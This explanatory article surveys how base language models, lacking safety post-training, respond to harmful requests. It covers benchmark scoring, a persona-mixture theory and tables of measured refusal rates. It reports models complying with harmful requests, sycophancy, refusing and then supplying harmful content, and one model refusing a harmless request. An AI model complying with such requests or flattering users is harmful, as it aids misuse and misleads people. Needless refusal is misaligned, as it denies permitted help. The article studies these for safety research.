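# How pretrained-only language models respond to chemical weapons and cybercrime requests

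## What a base model is and what counts as a failure

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text. Developers collect a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and train the model to predict how each passage continues. To make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers add a later stage, called post-training, in which they teach the model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some of them. They usually treat requests for help with chemical weapons and cybercrime as among the most important to refuse.

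Sources differ on whether a model refuses such requests before post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of what happens inside assistants when they refuse, assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later reported that three base models refused about half of the harmful requests they were given.

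How base models respond to harmful requests matters in practice because some developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. This allowed outsiders to test the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, and anyone else can run the same files, which have had no refusal training. Every assistant also starts out as a base model, and post-training may change it only slightly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this stage used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used for pretraining. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse, on three different models, and warns against treating any of them as a reliable defence.

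### The training objective

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training document it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The training loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that really stands at position t. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the position adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave it one chance in a hundred, the position adds 4.6. Training changes the weights, over and over, in whatever direction makes the sum smaller. To write something, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. What comes out after a prompt is the continuation.

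The training loss has no term for harm. It is computed from the model's probabilities in the same way whether the document is a safety manual or a criminal's notes. Predicting a refusal lowers the loss only when the training document continues with a refusal, and raises it when the document goes on to give the instructions. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a webpage is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

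In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a loss that rewards refusing. It included two terms for harmful requests. The first is −log p(refusal | request), where the refusal is a fixed text that the researchers wrote. The second is −log(1 − p(target | request)), which grows as the model gives more probability to the opening of a harmful answer. The first term has the same form as the pretraining loss and differs only in the text, because the researchers chose a refusal as the continuation. The second has no counterpart in pretraining. Pretraining also lowers the probability of continuations that don't appear in the document, but never because they are harmful.

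A base model can learn to refuse if its training text contains refusals, and some developers put them there. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset written for this purpose, in which dialogues pair a harmful request with a refusal and a short explanation. The source of refusals in commercial base models is less clear. In the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, readers pointed out that Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes pretraining text that earlier Qwen models had partly written, with instruction-following examples mixed in, and that Google had filtered "unsafe utterances" out of the text for Gemma 2. These still count as base models because they were trained only to predict the next token. But one reader reasonably doubted that they were "really pure", since a refusal from such a model may come less from the internet at large than from a choice its developer made.

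### One harmless request, three kinds of model

OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, the model it made by post-training GPT-3, included an example in which GPT-3, a base model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3 might well respond to such a prompt by writing similar phrases, and the published sample is a list of further requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang among other things. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". More requests are a plausible continuation because a webpage that contains one such request might easily be a list of them.

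InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. A helpful-only model and a chat model would both answer a harmless request like this one. Developers train a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to refuse, while a chat model has also had safety training. InstructGPT is somewhere between the two, because OpenAI asked its labellers to consider harm but still listed getting models to refuse certain instructions as an open problem. OpenAI also noted that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse.

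Instruction tuning and safety training have different effects on how a model responds to harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues put 200 plainly worded harmful requests to a range of models. Zephyr 7B, whose developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output, gave a harmful response to 83.0 percent of them. Llama 2 7B Chat, which had extensive safety training, gave none. Mistral 7B Instruct gave a harmful response to 46.0 percent, although according to the paper its developers used no specific safety measures. Something other than deliberate safety training therefore kept it from responding harmfully to about half of the requests. The paper does not establish the cause, but the model may have learned to refuse from its instruction data or during pretraining.

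### Five possible responses

A chat model's responses to a harmful request divide naturally into refusals and compliance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) divides them further into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. These four classes don't cover every response from a base model, since the moon-landing sample fits none of them. For a base model, at least five outcomes are worth distinguishing.

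The model may decline and give a reason, such as the danger or the law. It may also decline by claiming not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. *Base LLMs refuse too* calls this an "incompetent refusal" and found it among the responses of LLaMA 1 7B, an early Meta model. The model may give a harmful answer that is correct, or one that is wrong and typically full of hallucinated detail, meaning specific, plausible statements that are false or have no source. Or it may not answer at all and instead repeat the question, write a string of new questions or produce nonsense. Testers who used the layout Google designed for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on the base model got these non-answers so often that they had to change the layout before they could measure anything.

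| Response | Counts towards the refusal rate | Counts towards the harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | Yes | No |
| Refusal that claims not to understand | Yes | No |
| Correct harmful answer | No | Yes |
| Wrong harmful answer | No | Yes, if it is a clear attempt |
| Text that answers nothing | No | No |

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmful-response rate is the share whose response a judge marks as harmful. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. "Did not refuse" covers the last three rows of the table, and only two of those are harmful. If R is the refusal rate, H the harmful-response rate and U the share of responses that answer nothing, then R + H + U = 1, so treating 1 − R as the harmful-response rate overstates it by U. This error is small for a good chat model,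 where U is close to zero, but for a base model U can be most of the result. One of the testers reported, in the discussion under the same post, that Pythia 12B, an openly documented base model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests and otherwise often produced nonsense, so the remaining 87 percent can't all be counted as harmful help.

Implicit alignment here means any tendency to avoid harm that a model has learned from pretraining text alone. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term, and doesn't imply that the model has values. Implicit alignment fails on a request when the model continues with a harmful answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Wrong answers count as failures because the model still complied, and the result was harmless only because the model lacked knowledge that a larger one might have. Text that neither answers nor refuses is neither a success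 nor a failure, since it helps nobody but doesn't show that the model recognized the request as harmful. Refusals that claim not to understand the request are the hardest to classify. They are usually counted as refusals, but the same words would also fit a harmless question that the model couldn't answer.

For that reason, a refusal rate means little without a harmless comparison. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the harmful ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model built with safety in mind, refused a harmless request to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison into its test of biological research prompts. It has 47 sets of three prompts, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same task,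 so that only the level of risk changes within a set. The base models in the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* pass a rougher version of this check, refusing only 3 percent of harmless requests.

### How a benchmark produces a rate

A benchmark of harmful requests is a set of prompts sorted into categories. A model responds to each prompt, and a judge, which may be a person, a language model or a simple program, labels each response. Most problems with these benchmarks come from the judge. The rate for a label is the number of responses given that label divided by the number of prompts.

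HarmBench is the benchmark that comes up most often in this field. Mazeika and colleagues started from the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand, leaving out those that most people might want for an innocent purpose. The behaviours fall into seven categories: cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion; chemical and biological weapons and drugs; copyright violations; misinformation and disinformation; harassment and bullying; illegal activities; and general harm. HarmBench also divides them by form into 200 standard requests that stand alone, 100 that come with a passage of background text, 100 that ask for copyrighted works and 110 that involve images. The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained for the job, except on copyright, where a program checks for the protected text.

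HarmBench's rules fit the table above fairly well. A response counts as harmful if it is a clear attempt to do what the request asked, so code with errors still counts. Vague or very short responses do not count, and neither does text that merely discusses the subject. This standard is meant to separate a model's safety from its competence. Because correct and incorrect harmful answers count equally, a HarmBench rate does not measure how dangerous the answers were.

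The choice of judge matters more for base models than for any others. An older method looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues tested this method on random harmless paragraphs, where the right label is always "not harmful", and found that it was right 28.2 percent of the time, against 98.0 percent for their own judge. A confused base model writes similar text. *Base LLMs refuse too* also used phrase-matching, but to count refusals. According to the paper, this would probably miss some refusals in unusual wording, which would make its figures too low.

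The same benchmark can produce different failure rates depending on how it is run. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a Stanford page with results for 81 models, takes its data from a leaderboard that puts each request to the model directly and uses a different judge from the original study, which also wrapped requests in a range of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, with phrase-matching, changing the maximum number of tokens a model could write could change the rate by up to 30 percent. They fixed the maximum at 512.

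The larger difficulty is that HarmBench, according to its designers, does not support models that cannot follow individual instructions. A base model given a bare request may write more requests, so researchers who want to test one have to present the request as a dialogue or as the beginning of a text for the model to complete. *Beyond Safe Data* uses the second method in a test called JB-Completions, on which its baseline model, before any fine-tuning, had a harmful-response rate of 9.89 percent. The rate alone does not show how many of the other responses were refusals and how many were text that did not address the request.

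## Theory: why predicting text leads a model to follow the request's intent

GPT-3 continued the moon-landing prompt with a list of further requests, which suits only one kind of document. On an advice forum, the same request would usually be followed by an answer, and in a novel the next line could be almost anything. A model predicts text better if it can tell from the wording and layout which kind of document it is continuing, so training favours models that can.

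Theorists write this idea as a sum over possible sources:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible continuation, and z is a source, meaning a kind of document and the kind of author who writes it. The weight of a source given the prompt is p(z | x), and p(y | x, z) is the probability that this source would continue with y. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to p(z) p(x | z), so a source counts for more if it is common in the training text and often produces text like the prompt. The network has no built-in list of sources and outputs only the left-hand side, but the claim is that training leads it to approximate the right-hand side.

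In theory, a base model follows the intent of a request because the request is evidence about what text comes next. People mostly write questions where they expect an answer, and the answer usually addresses what they wanted. A harmful purpose affects the model's response only if the training text contains refusals of similar requests.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a model responding to a harmful question gives a weight of 0.60 to sources that answer, 0.10 to sources that refuse and 0.30 to text that goes off topic. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each source always behaves as described. The model then answers 60 percent of the time and refuses 10 percent of the time.

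If the model is retrained with ten times as much refusing text in its data, the weight for refusal rises from 0.10 to 1.00. The three weights now add up to 1.90, and dividing each by 1.90 gives the new probabilities. Refusal rises to about 53 percent and answering falls to about 32 percent. The training objective is unchanged, and nobody has rewarded the model for refusing.

| Change | Answers | Refuses | Goes off topic |
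|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Ten times as much refusing text | 31.6% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| All answering text removed | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Same model, with a layout that cuts the off-topic weight to a tenth | 82.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |

Only the prompt changes in the last row. A layout that looks like a question followed by a reply makes off-topic text less likely, so the rates of refusals and harmful answers both rise, but their ratio stays at six to one. Two testers who use different prompt layouts could therefore correctly report quite different refusal rates for the same base model.

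Adding refusals also has diminishing returns. In this example, a developer would need 81 times the original amount of refusing text to reach a refusal rate of 90 percent, and 891 times to reach 99 percent. This assumes that the added refusals follow questions like the one in the prompt. If they follow very different questions, the weight rises by less, and the formula can't be used to calculate the increase, because it depends on how the network generalises from one request to another.

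### From tasks to authors

Researchers first applied the formula to language models to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it for this task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers what the lines have in common. Short biographies often give a person's name and then their nationality, and a model that has already learned this pattern only has to identify it in the prompt.

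They proved a version of this for artificial text. A hidden Markov model generates every document by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token from each, and a latent "concept" sets the probabilities of the moves. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average per example of the logarithm of the text's probability under the wrong concept divided by its probability under the right one. If r settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero as examples are added. With r = −1, ten examples divide it by about 22,000. The proof assumes that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

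Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about ten million tokens of such text, generated from five concepts. The models did better when prompts contained more or longer examples. They failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. If large models behave the same way, a base model whose training text contained nothing like a refusal would have no refusing source to select.

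The theorem has limited bearing on harmful requests because it describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas a harmful request is usually a single short prompt. One question may be poor evidence about its source. The model would then keep weight on several sources, and repeated samples should give different kinds of response. The proof also assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, doubted that results about hidden Markov models carry over to natural language, and looked for evidence in real models. They used a small model to learn a few artificial tokens that stood for a task, chose the examples that best predicted those tokens, and gave the examples to larger models. On average, across eight GPT models and eight text-classification datasets, these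 examples worked better than those picked by other methods. This supports the idea that real models infer something like a task, but it is weaker evidence that they infer an author with a purpose.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment with an invented encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and each type writes a third of the articles. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author and 36 percent only with an O-type author. A simple linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article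 with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

The network could continue an article in the manner of any author, depending on the text so far, but as a whole it believed neither set of statements. Andreas points out that a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs and acquires one as it samples words. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it then has to predict what else a person who believes this would say. The same should hold for refusals. In the worked example, if the model's first sentence is one that refusing sources write fifty times as often as the others, the weight on refusing rises from 0.10 to about 0.85, and the rest of the response will probably be a refusal.

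Andreas's evidence from large models comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of the answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought about them carefully, 58 percent were truthful, and when it contained conspiracy theories, fewer than 20 percent were. None of these prompts included information about the questions. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had become better at predicting what people on the internet say. Andreas warns that prompts can lead models to simulate "users with malign intentions" in the same way. He also cautions that the evidence is limited, since even with the Professor Smith prompt 42 percent of the answers were wrong, and the experiments he reviews found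 only narrow pieces of what an author believes or wants.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, extends the idea from base models to assistants. Here the source z is a character. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then provides evidence about one character, the Assistant. When developers train on a response, the model gives more weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and less to the others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim no originality and credit earlier writers, including Andreas and janus ("Simulators", 2022).

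If a base model's prompt is a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model continues the assistant's part, and its training text leaves open whether that assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Whether the assistant refuses a harmful request depends on how often similar characters refuse in the training text, and web pages now include a good deal of writing by real AI assistants that refuse such requests. In this picture, implicit alignment is a property of the characters a model has learned to imitate, so it can change with the character.

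Marks and colleagues compared a base model directly with its post-trained version in one experiment. In the prompt, a person offers two tasks, one that Claude prefers and one that it avoids, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The model had to predict how the coin landed. In one version, where the avoided task was seriously harmful, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and with the other side 1 percent of the time. Over 50 versions, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50 percent. That is the right prediction for a fair coin, so the result doesn't show whether the base model would have helped with the harmful task, but it suggests that the strong leaning against such tasks came from post-training.

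The persona selection model is less well supported for assistants than for base models. Some of the evidence fits it well. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for a biological weapon, again outside a dialogue, it changed the subject every time. A model that only predicted text would probably continue the instructions at least sometimes. Marks and colleagues accept this as evidence against the extreme view that assistants still only predict text, and they leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

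Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, later tested whether a little safety training changes a model's whole character. They trained a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. In some versions the harmful requests all concerned harassment, and in others they all concerned illegal acts. These narrowly trained models still did significantly better than the original on HarmBench as a whole, and on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training examples. The models may have learned a more ethical character, or perhaps they only learned to refuse anything that looks harmful. However, they also tended to endorse the particular ethical theory behind their training examples, which a habit of refusing wouldn't explain. Because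 the starting model already followed instructions, the experiment doesn't show what an untuned base model would do.

### Do base models side with the user?

A simpler explanation is that base models go along with harmful requests because they go along with users in general. The main evidence is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. In the test, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, such as that research on text generation is going well, and then asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim about that subject. The model chooses between two answers, one of which matches the user's opinion.

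*openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) reports that Anthropic found agreement with the user rose dramatically with model size and hardly depended on the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. The effect appeared even in models without this training. One reader of the published plot estimated that the largest base model agreed with the user about 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

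nostalgebraist found this hard to believe because the prompt contains almost no information about the assistant. A well-calibrated predictor has no obvious reason to be confident that this character shares the user's opinion. To check, nostalgebraist ran the test's questions about language research on OpenAI's models and averaged the probability that each gave to the user's side. The base model davinci came out at 53.7 percent, with an interval of 51.2 to 56.4, and the newer davinci-002 at 53.5 percent. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7 percent over 1,000 questions. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were strongly sycophantic, and in an earlier run of the same test both had agreed with the user more than 90 percent of the time.

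Commenters on the post suggested several reasons for the disagreement. One commenter, who had co-written the paper, pointed out that the Anthropic team had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, which can exaggerate a slight preference. nostalgebraist added that measure and got very similar results. Another reader noticed that the original prompts ended with a few words introducing the answer. With those words restored, davinci rose to 56.7 percent and davinci-002 fell to 52.6 percent. A third suggested that Anthropic's starting model might already have had some assistant training, but nostalgebraist had previously asked Ethan Perez about this, and after reading his answer the reader called the result "pretty odd". None of these explanations accounts for the disagreement. The two companies trained their models on different text, which may be the reason, but nobody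 in the discussion could test this.

The general claim that base models side with the user is therefore too strong. Even if it held for opinions, it might not hold for requests. People on the internet often disagree with each other's opinions, but when someone asks how to do something, most people who reply try to help. A base model trained on such text could agree with a user's views only slightly more than half the time and still answer most of their questions.

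### What could count against the theory

If the mixture account is right, a base model's response to the same harmful request will vary from one sample to the next, and will change with layout and with hints about who is writing. Refusals will become more common when similar refusals become more common in the training text. Answers with invented details should also occur, because an answering source may write confidently about things the model has learned little about.

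The theory's weakness in the sycophancy dispute is that it could explain either result. It could attribute a base model's agreement with the user to many agreeable assistants in the training text, and a lack of agreement to a mixture of assistants. One commenter under nostalgebraist's post made nearly this point, guessing that some prompts would make a base model always agree and others would make it disagree, because websites differ in the same way.

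The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any choice of z, so no set of responses can contradict it until someone specifies the sources and their weights. The literature allows many choices. In *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), the latent variable can be anything from a writing style to the numerical parameters of a task, and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) accepts any latent information that helps in-context learning as a "concept". The persona selection model is hard to contradict for another reason. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is failing to simulate a competent character. They may be right, but if the theory can always explain a strange response as a poor imitation of a normal character,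 very few responses will count against it.

A fair test must specify the sources and their weights before anyone looks at the model's responses. Andreas could do this because he designed the encyclopedia and knew that each type of author had written a third of the articles. The network's output came close to those shares. For a real base model, researchers could search the training text for questions similar to a given request, count how often an answer, a refusal or something else follows, and use the counts to predict the model's refusal rate. The prediction would fail if the model refused most requests although its training text contained almost no refusals of similar ones. Researchers could also train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer refusals. If a large increase in refusals of similar requests did not change the refusal rate, the account would be wrong about harmful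 requests, even if it explains in-context learning well.

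## Direct tests of how often base models refuse

Until 2024, researchers commonly assumed that a model learns to refuse only during post-training. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* states that base models "do not refuse harmful requests", but its experiment compared the internal activity of base and chat models reading the same requests, and didn't count how often base models refused. The base models received each request with only a line break after it. A base model is unlikely to respond as an assistant to such a prompt, because nothing in the text suggests that an assistant is present.

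An older study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), seemed to support the same conclusion. Anthropic had red teamers, people who try to draw harmful output from a model, attack four kinds of model in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The four kinds were a plain language model; a language model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; a model with rejection sampling, which generates several responses and discards the more harmful ones; and a model post-trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. The plain language model was about as easy to attack at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion.

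A flat trend is still compatible with a fair number of refusals, because how hard a model is to attack differs from how often it declines plain requests. An attacker can reword a request after the model declines it. The harmful outputs in Anthropic's 38,961 recorded attacks also ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content.

### The 2024 count

Kissane and colleagues counted refusals directly in *Base LLMs refuse too*. One of them, Neel Nanda, had also worked on the earlier paper, and they admit in the post that they had been wrong about what post-training does.

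The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to three base models and a chat version of each. The base models were Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. The chat version of LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B, which is built on it. Each request appeared as the user's line in a dialogue, and the model had to write the assistant's line. Vicuna's prompt normally begins with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. The researchers left this out for LLaMA 1 so that the base model couldn't pick up the role from it.

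The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so each request produced one fixed response. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The researchers also checked responses by hand.

On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests. The base models were sixteen times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, so they were not refusing at random.

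The exact figure is less certain. The standard error of a refusal rate p measured on n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points for p = 0.48 and n = 100. A single model's true rate on requests of this kind could therefore easily be 10 points higher or lower than its measured rate.

Greedy decoding can also distort the refusal rate. Suppose a model gives refusals a total probability of 40 percent, all beginning with the same word, and the remaining 60 percent is spread evenly over ten other opening words, at 6 percent each. Greedy decoding will start a refusal every time, although random sampling would produce one only 40 percent of the time. It understates refusals when harmful answers share an opening and refusals don't. A greedy refusal rate is the share of requests on which choosing the most likely word at each step produces a refusal, and it shouldn't be read as the weight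 that the model gives to refusing sources.

Qwen and Gemma often refused in much the same words as a chat model. LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long, moralistic explanations. Sometimes LLaMA 1 merely repeated the request. Kissane and colleagues advised against relying heavily on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's response considerably. They acknowledged that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B, and considered their own main contribution to be the experiments on the models' internals, which suggest that Qwen and Gemma refuse by much the same mechanism before and after post-training.

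### Pythia and the polite assistant

A reader suggested testing Pythia because its training data is public. One of the researchers tested Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a documented dataset from 2020. Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a bare dialogue layout, and all of them when the researcher added the introduction that Vicuna uses, in which a curious user talks to an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers.

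The introduction doesn't prohibit harm or mention refusing. If a base model is a mixture of characters, the introduction makes one kind of character much more probable, and that kind apparently refuses often. Another reader made the same point by guessing that a base model would expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples than an assistant.

Part of the jump might have come from a drop in nonsense, which Pythia often wrote with the bare layout and might have written less often when given a clearer description of the situation. If the description had only eliminated nonsense, the refusal rate would have risen from 13 percent to 13/(13 + A), where A is the percentage of requests that Pythia had originally answered. With A at 10, the new rate would be about 57 percent. It could reach 100 percent only if Pythia had originally answered almost no requests. So either Pythia was hardly ever giving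 harmful answers, or the description moved it from answering to refusing. The researcher didn't report how many answers were harmful, so both remain possible.

Many of Pythia's refusals also included statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. One of the researchers guessed that Pythia picked this up from ordinary internet text, where people very often reply that they can't help because they don't know how. If so, the 100 percent refusal rate may have little to do with harm. The researcher gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same introduction, so we can't tell whether Pythia refused because the requests were dangerous or because it was imitating an assistant that can't do much.

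### Later counts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also counted refusals by their opening words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 percent of 100 harmful prompts and 1 percent of 100 harmless ones, while the chat version refused 98 percent of the harmful prompts. An appendix to *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often base models refused 200 direct requests from the GuidedBench benchmark: 97.5 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B, 47.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5 percent for Ministral 3 8B.

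In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse before safety training, as a first step towards finding the parts of a network that produce refusals. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, they report refusal rates of 48 percent for Llama 3 8B, 35 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and a little under 16 percent for Mistral 7B. On 159 requests from HarmBench, the rates were 55, 61 and 36 percent respectively.

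The low end of this range is doubtful. Yu and colleagues present all three models as pretrained only, but they also say they used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral in their training experiments because the base version didn't reliably follow the dialogue format. Their HarmBench table labels the model as instruction-tuned, and the BeaverTails figure may well come from the instruction-tuned version too. If it does, no confirmed base model in *SafeEvo* refused less than 35 percent of requests. The appendix also describes the BeaverTails test as having 50 prompts, which can only produce even percentages, but none of the three published rates is an even percentage.

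| Source | Base model | Harmful requests | Refused by base model | Refused by chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 100, JailbreakBench | 48% | 90% |
| Follow-up to the same post | Pythia 12B, bare dialogue | Not stated | 13% | None tested |
| Follow-up to the same post | Pythia 12B, polite assistant described | Not stated | 100% | None tested |
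| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 21% | 98% |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 200, GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | Qwen 3.5 9B | 200, GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | Ministral 3 8B | 200, GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails; HarmBench | 48.04%; 55.35% | Not reported |
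| Yu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | BeaverTails; HarmBench | 35.15%; 61.01% | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, perhaps instruction-tuned | BeaverTails; HarmBench | 15.63%; 35.85% | Not reported |

Every model in the table refused at least some harmful requests, so the old assumption was wrong as a general claim. The refusal rates vary too widely for an average to mean much.

### Why the rates differ

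The table lists two refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, 21 and 47.5 percent. The standard errors are about 4 and 3.5 points, so the 26.5-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both tests used the same base model, so the remaining explanations are differences in the requests, the prompt format and how refusals were counted.

The choice of requests alone can greatly change the measured rate of harmful responses. Yu and colleagues used the same judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to mark the responses of Qwen 2.5 7B on several benchmarks before any safety training. The harmful-response rate was 7.5 percent on AdvBench, 34 percent on HarmBench and 61.5 percent on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which superficially resemble harmless requests. Qwen refused 5.2 percent of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while Llama 3 8B refused 0.8 percent. These models therefore separate harmful from harmless requests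 to some degree, but much less well when the harm isn't obvious from the wording.

The Pythia result is the clearest sign of how much prompt format matters. A two-sentence description of the user and the assistant changed the refusal rate by 87 points, more than the gap between any two models in the GuidedBench test. Giving every model the same prompt format can still be unfair to some of them, since a layout found in one base model's training text may be missing from another's.

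Researchers also disagree about what to count. Phrase-matching probably misses more refusals for LLaMA 1 and Pythia than for models that write like ChatGPT, but it can also overcount. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* searches the whole response for stock refusal phrases, while Kissane and colleagues looked only at the opening. A base model often continues past the end of its reply and invents the user's next message and another answer, so searching the whole response could count a refusal of an invented question. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by cutting each response where the next speaker began, removing any repetition of the prompt and classifying the first 150 characters of the rest.

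A response can also open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. The appendix to the 2024 paper on refusal includes an example, along with harmless responses that contain no refusal phrase, such as one that politely corrects a false claim in the request. All of its examples come from chat models that the researchers had altered, but the counts in *SafeEvo* suggest that base models also refuse and then supply harmful content. On HarmBench, 55.35 percent of Llama 3 8B's 159 responses (88) counted as refusals, and the judge marked 48.43 percent (77) as harmful. These add up to 165, so at least six responses must have received both labels.

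Refusals, harmful responses and non-answers add up to 100 percent only when every response gets exactly one label, which isn't the case here. Of Qwen 2.5 7B's 159 responses, 97 were refusals and 52 were harmful, so at least 10 were neither. For the Mistral model, 57 were refusals and 67 were harmful, so at least 35, or 22 percent, were neither. Reading its 36 percent refusal rate as a 64 percent rate of harmful help would therefore overstate the harm by at least 22 points. Ministral's 29.5 percent refusal rate on GuidedBench can't be converted into a rate of harmful help either, because the appendix doesn't report how many of the other responses were harmful.

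Weak models write more nonsense, which lowers their refusal rate, but they may also claim incompetence more often, which raises it. Kissane and colleagues thought that LLaMA 1's limited ability might explain some of its differences from the newer models. Capable base models can also be hard to test. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card (2023), the safety report released with the model, that expert red teamers, whose job was to find dangerous behaviour, had difficulty using the base version. A lack of harmful output in a test may therefore only mean that the testers couldn't get the model to do what they wanted.

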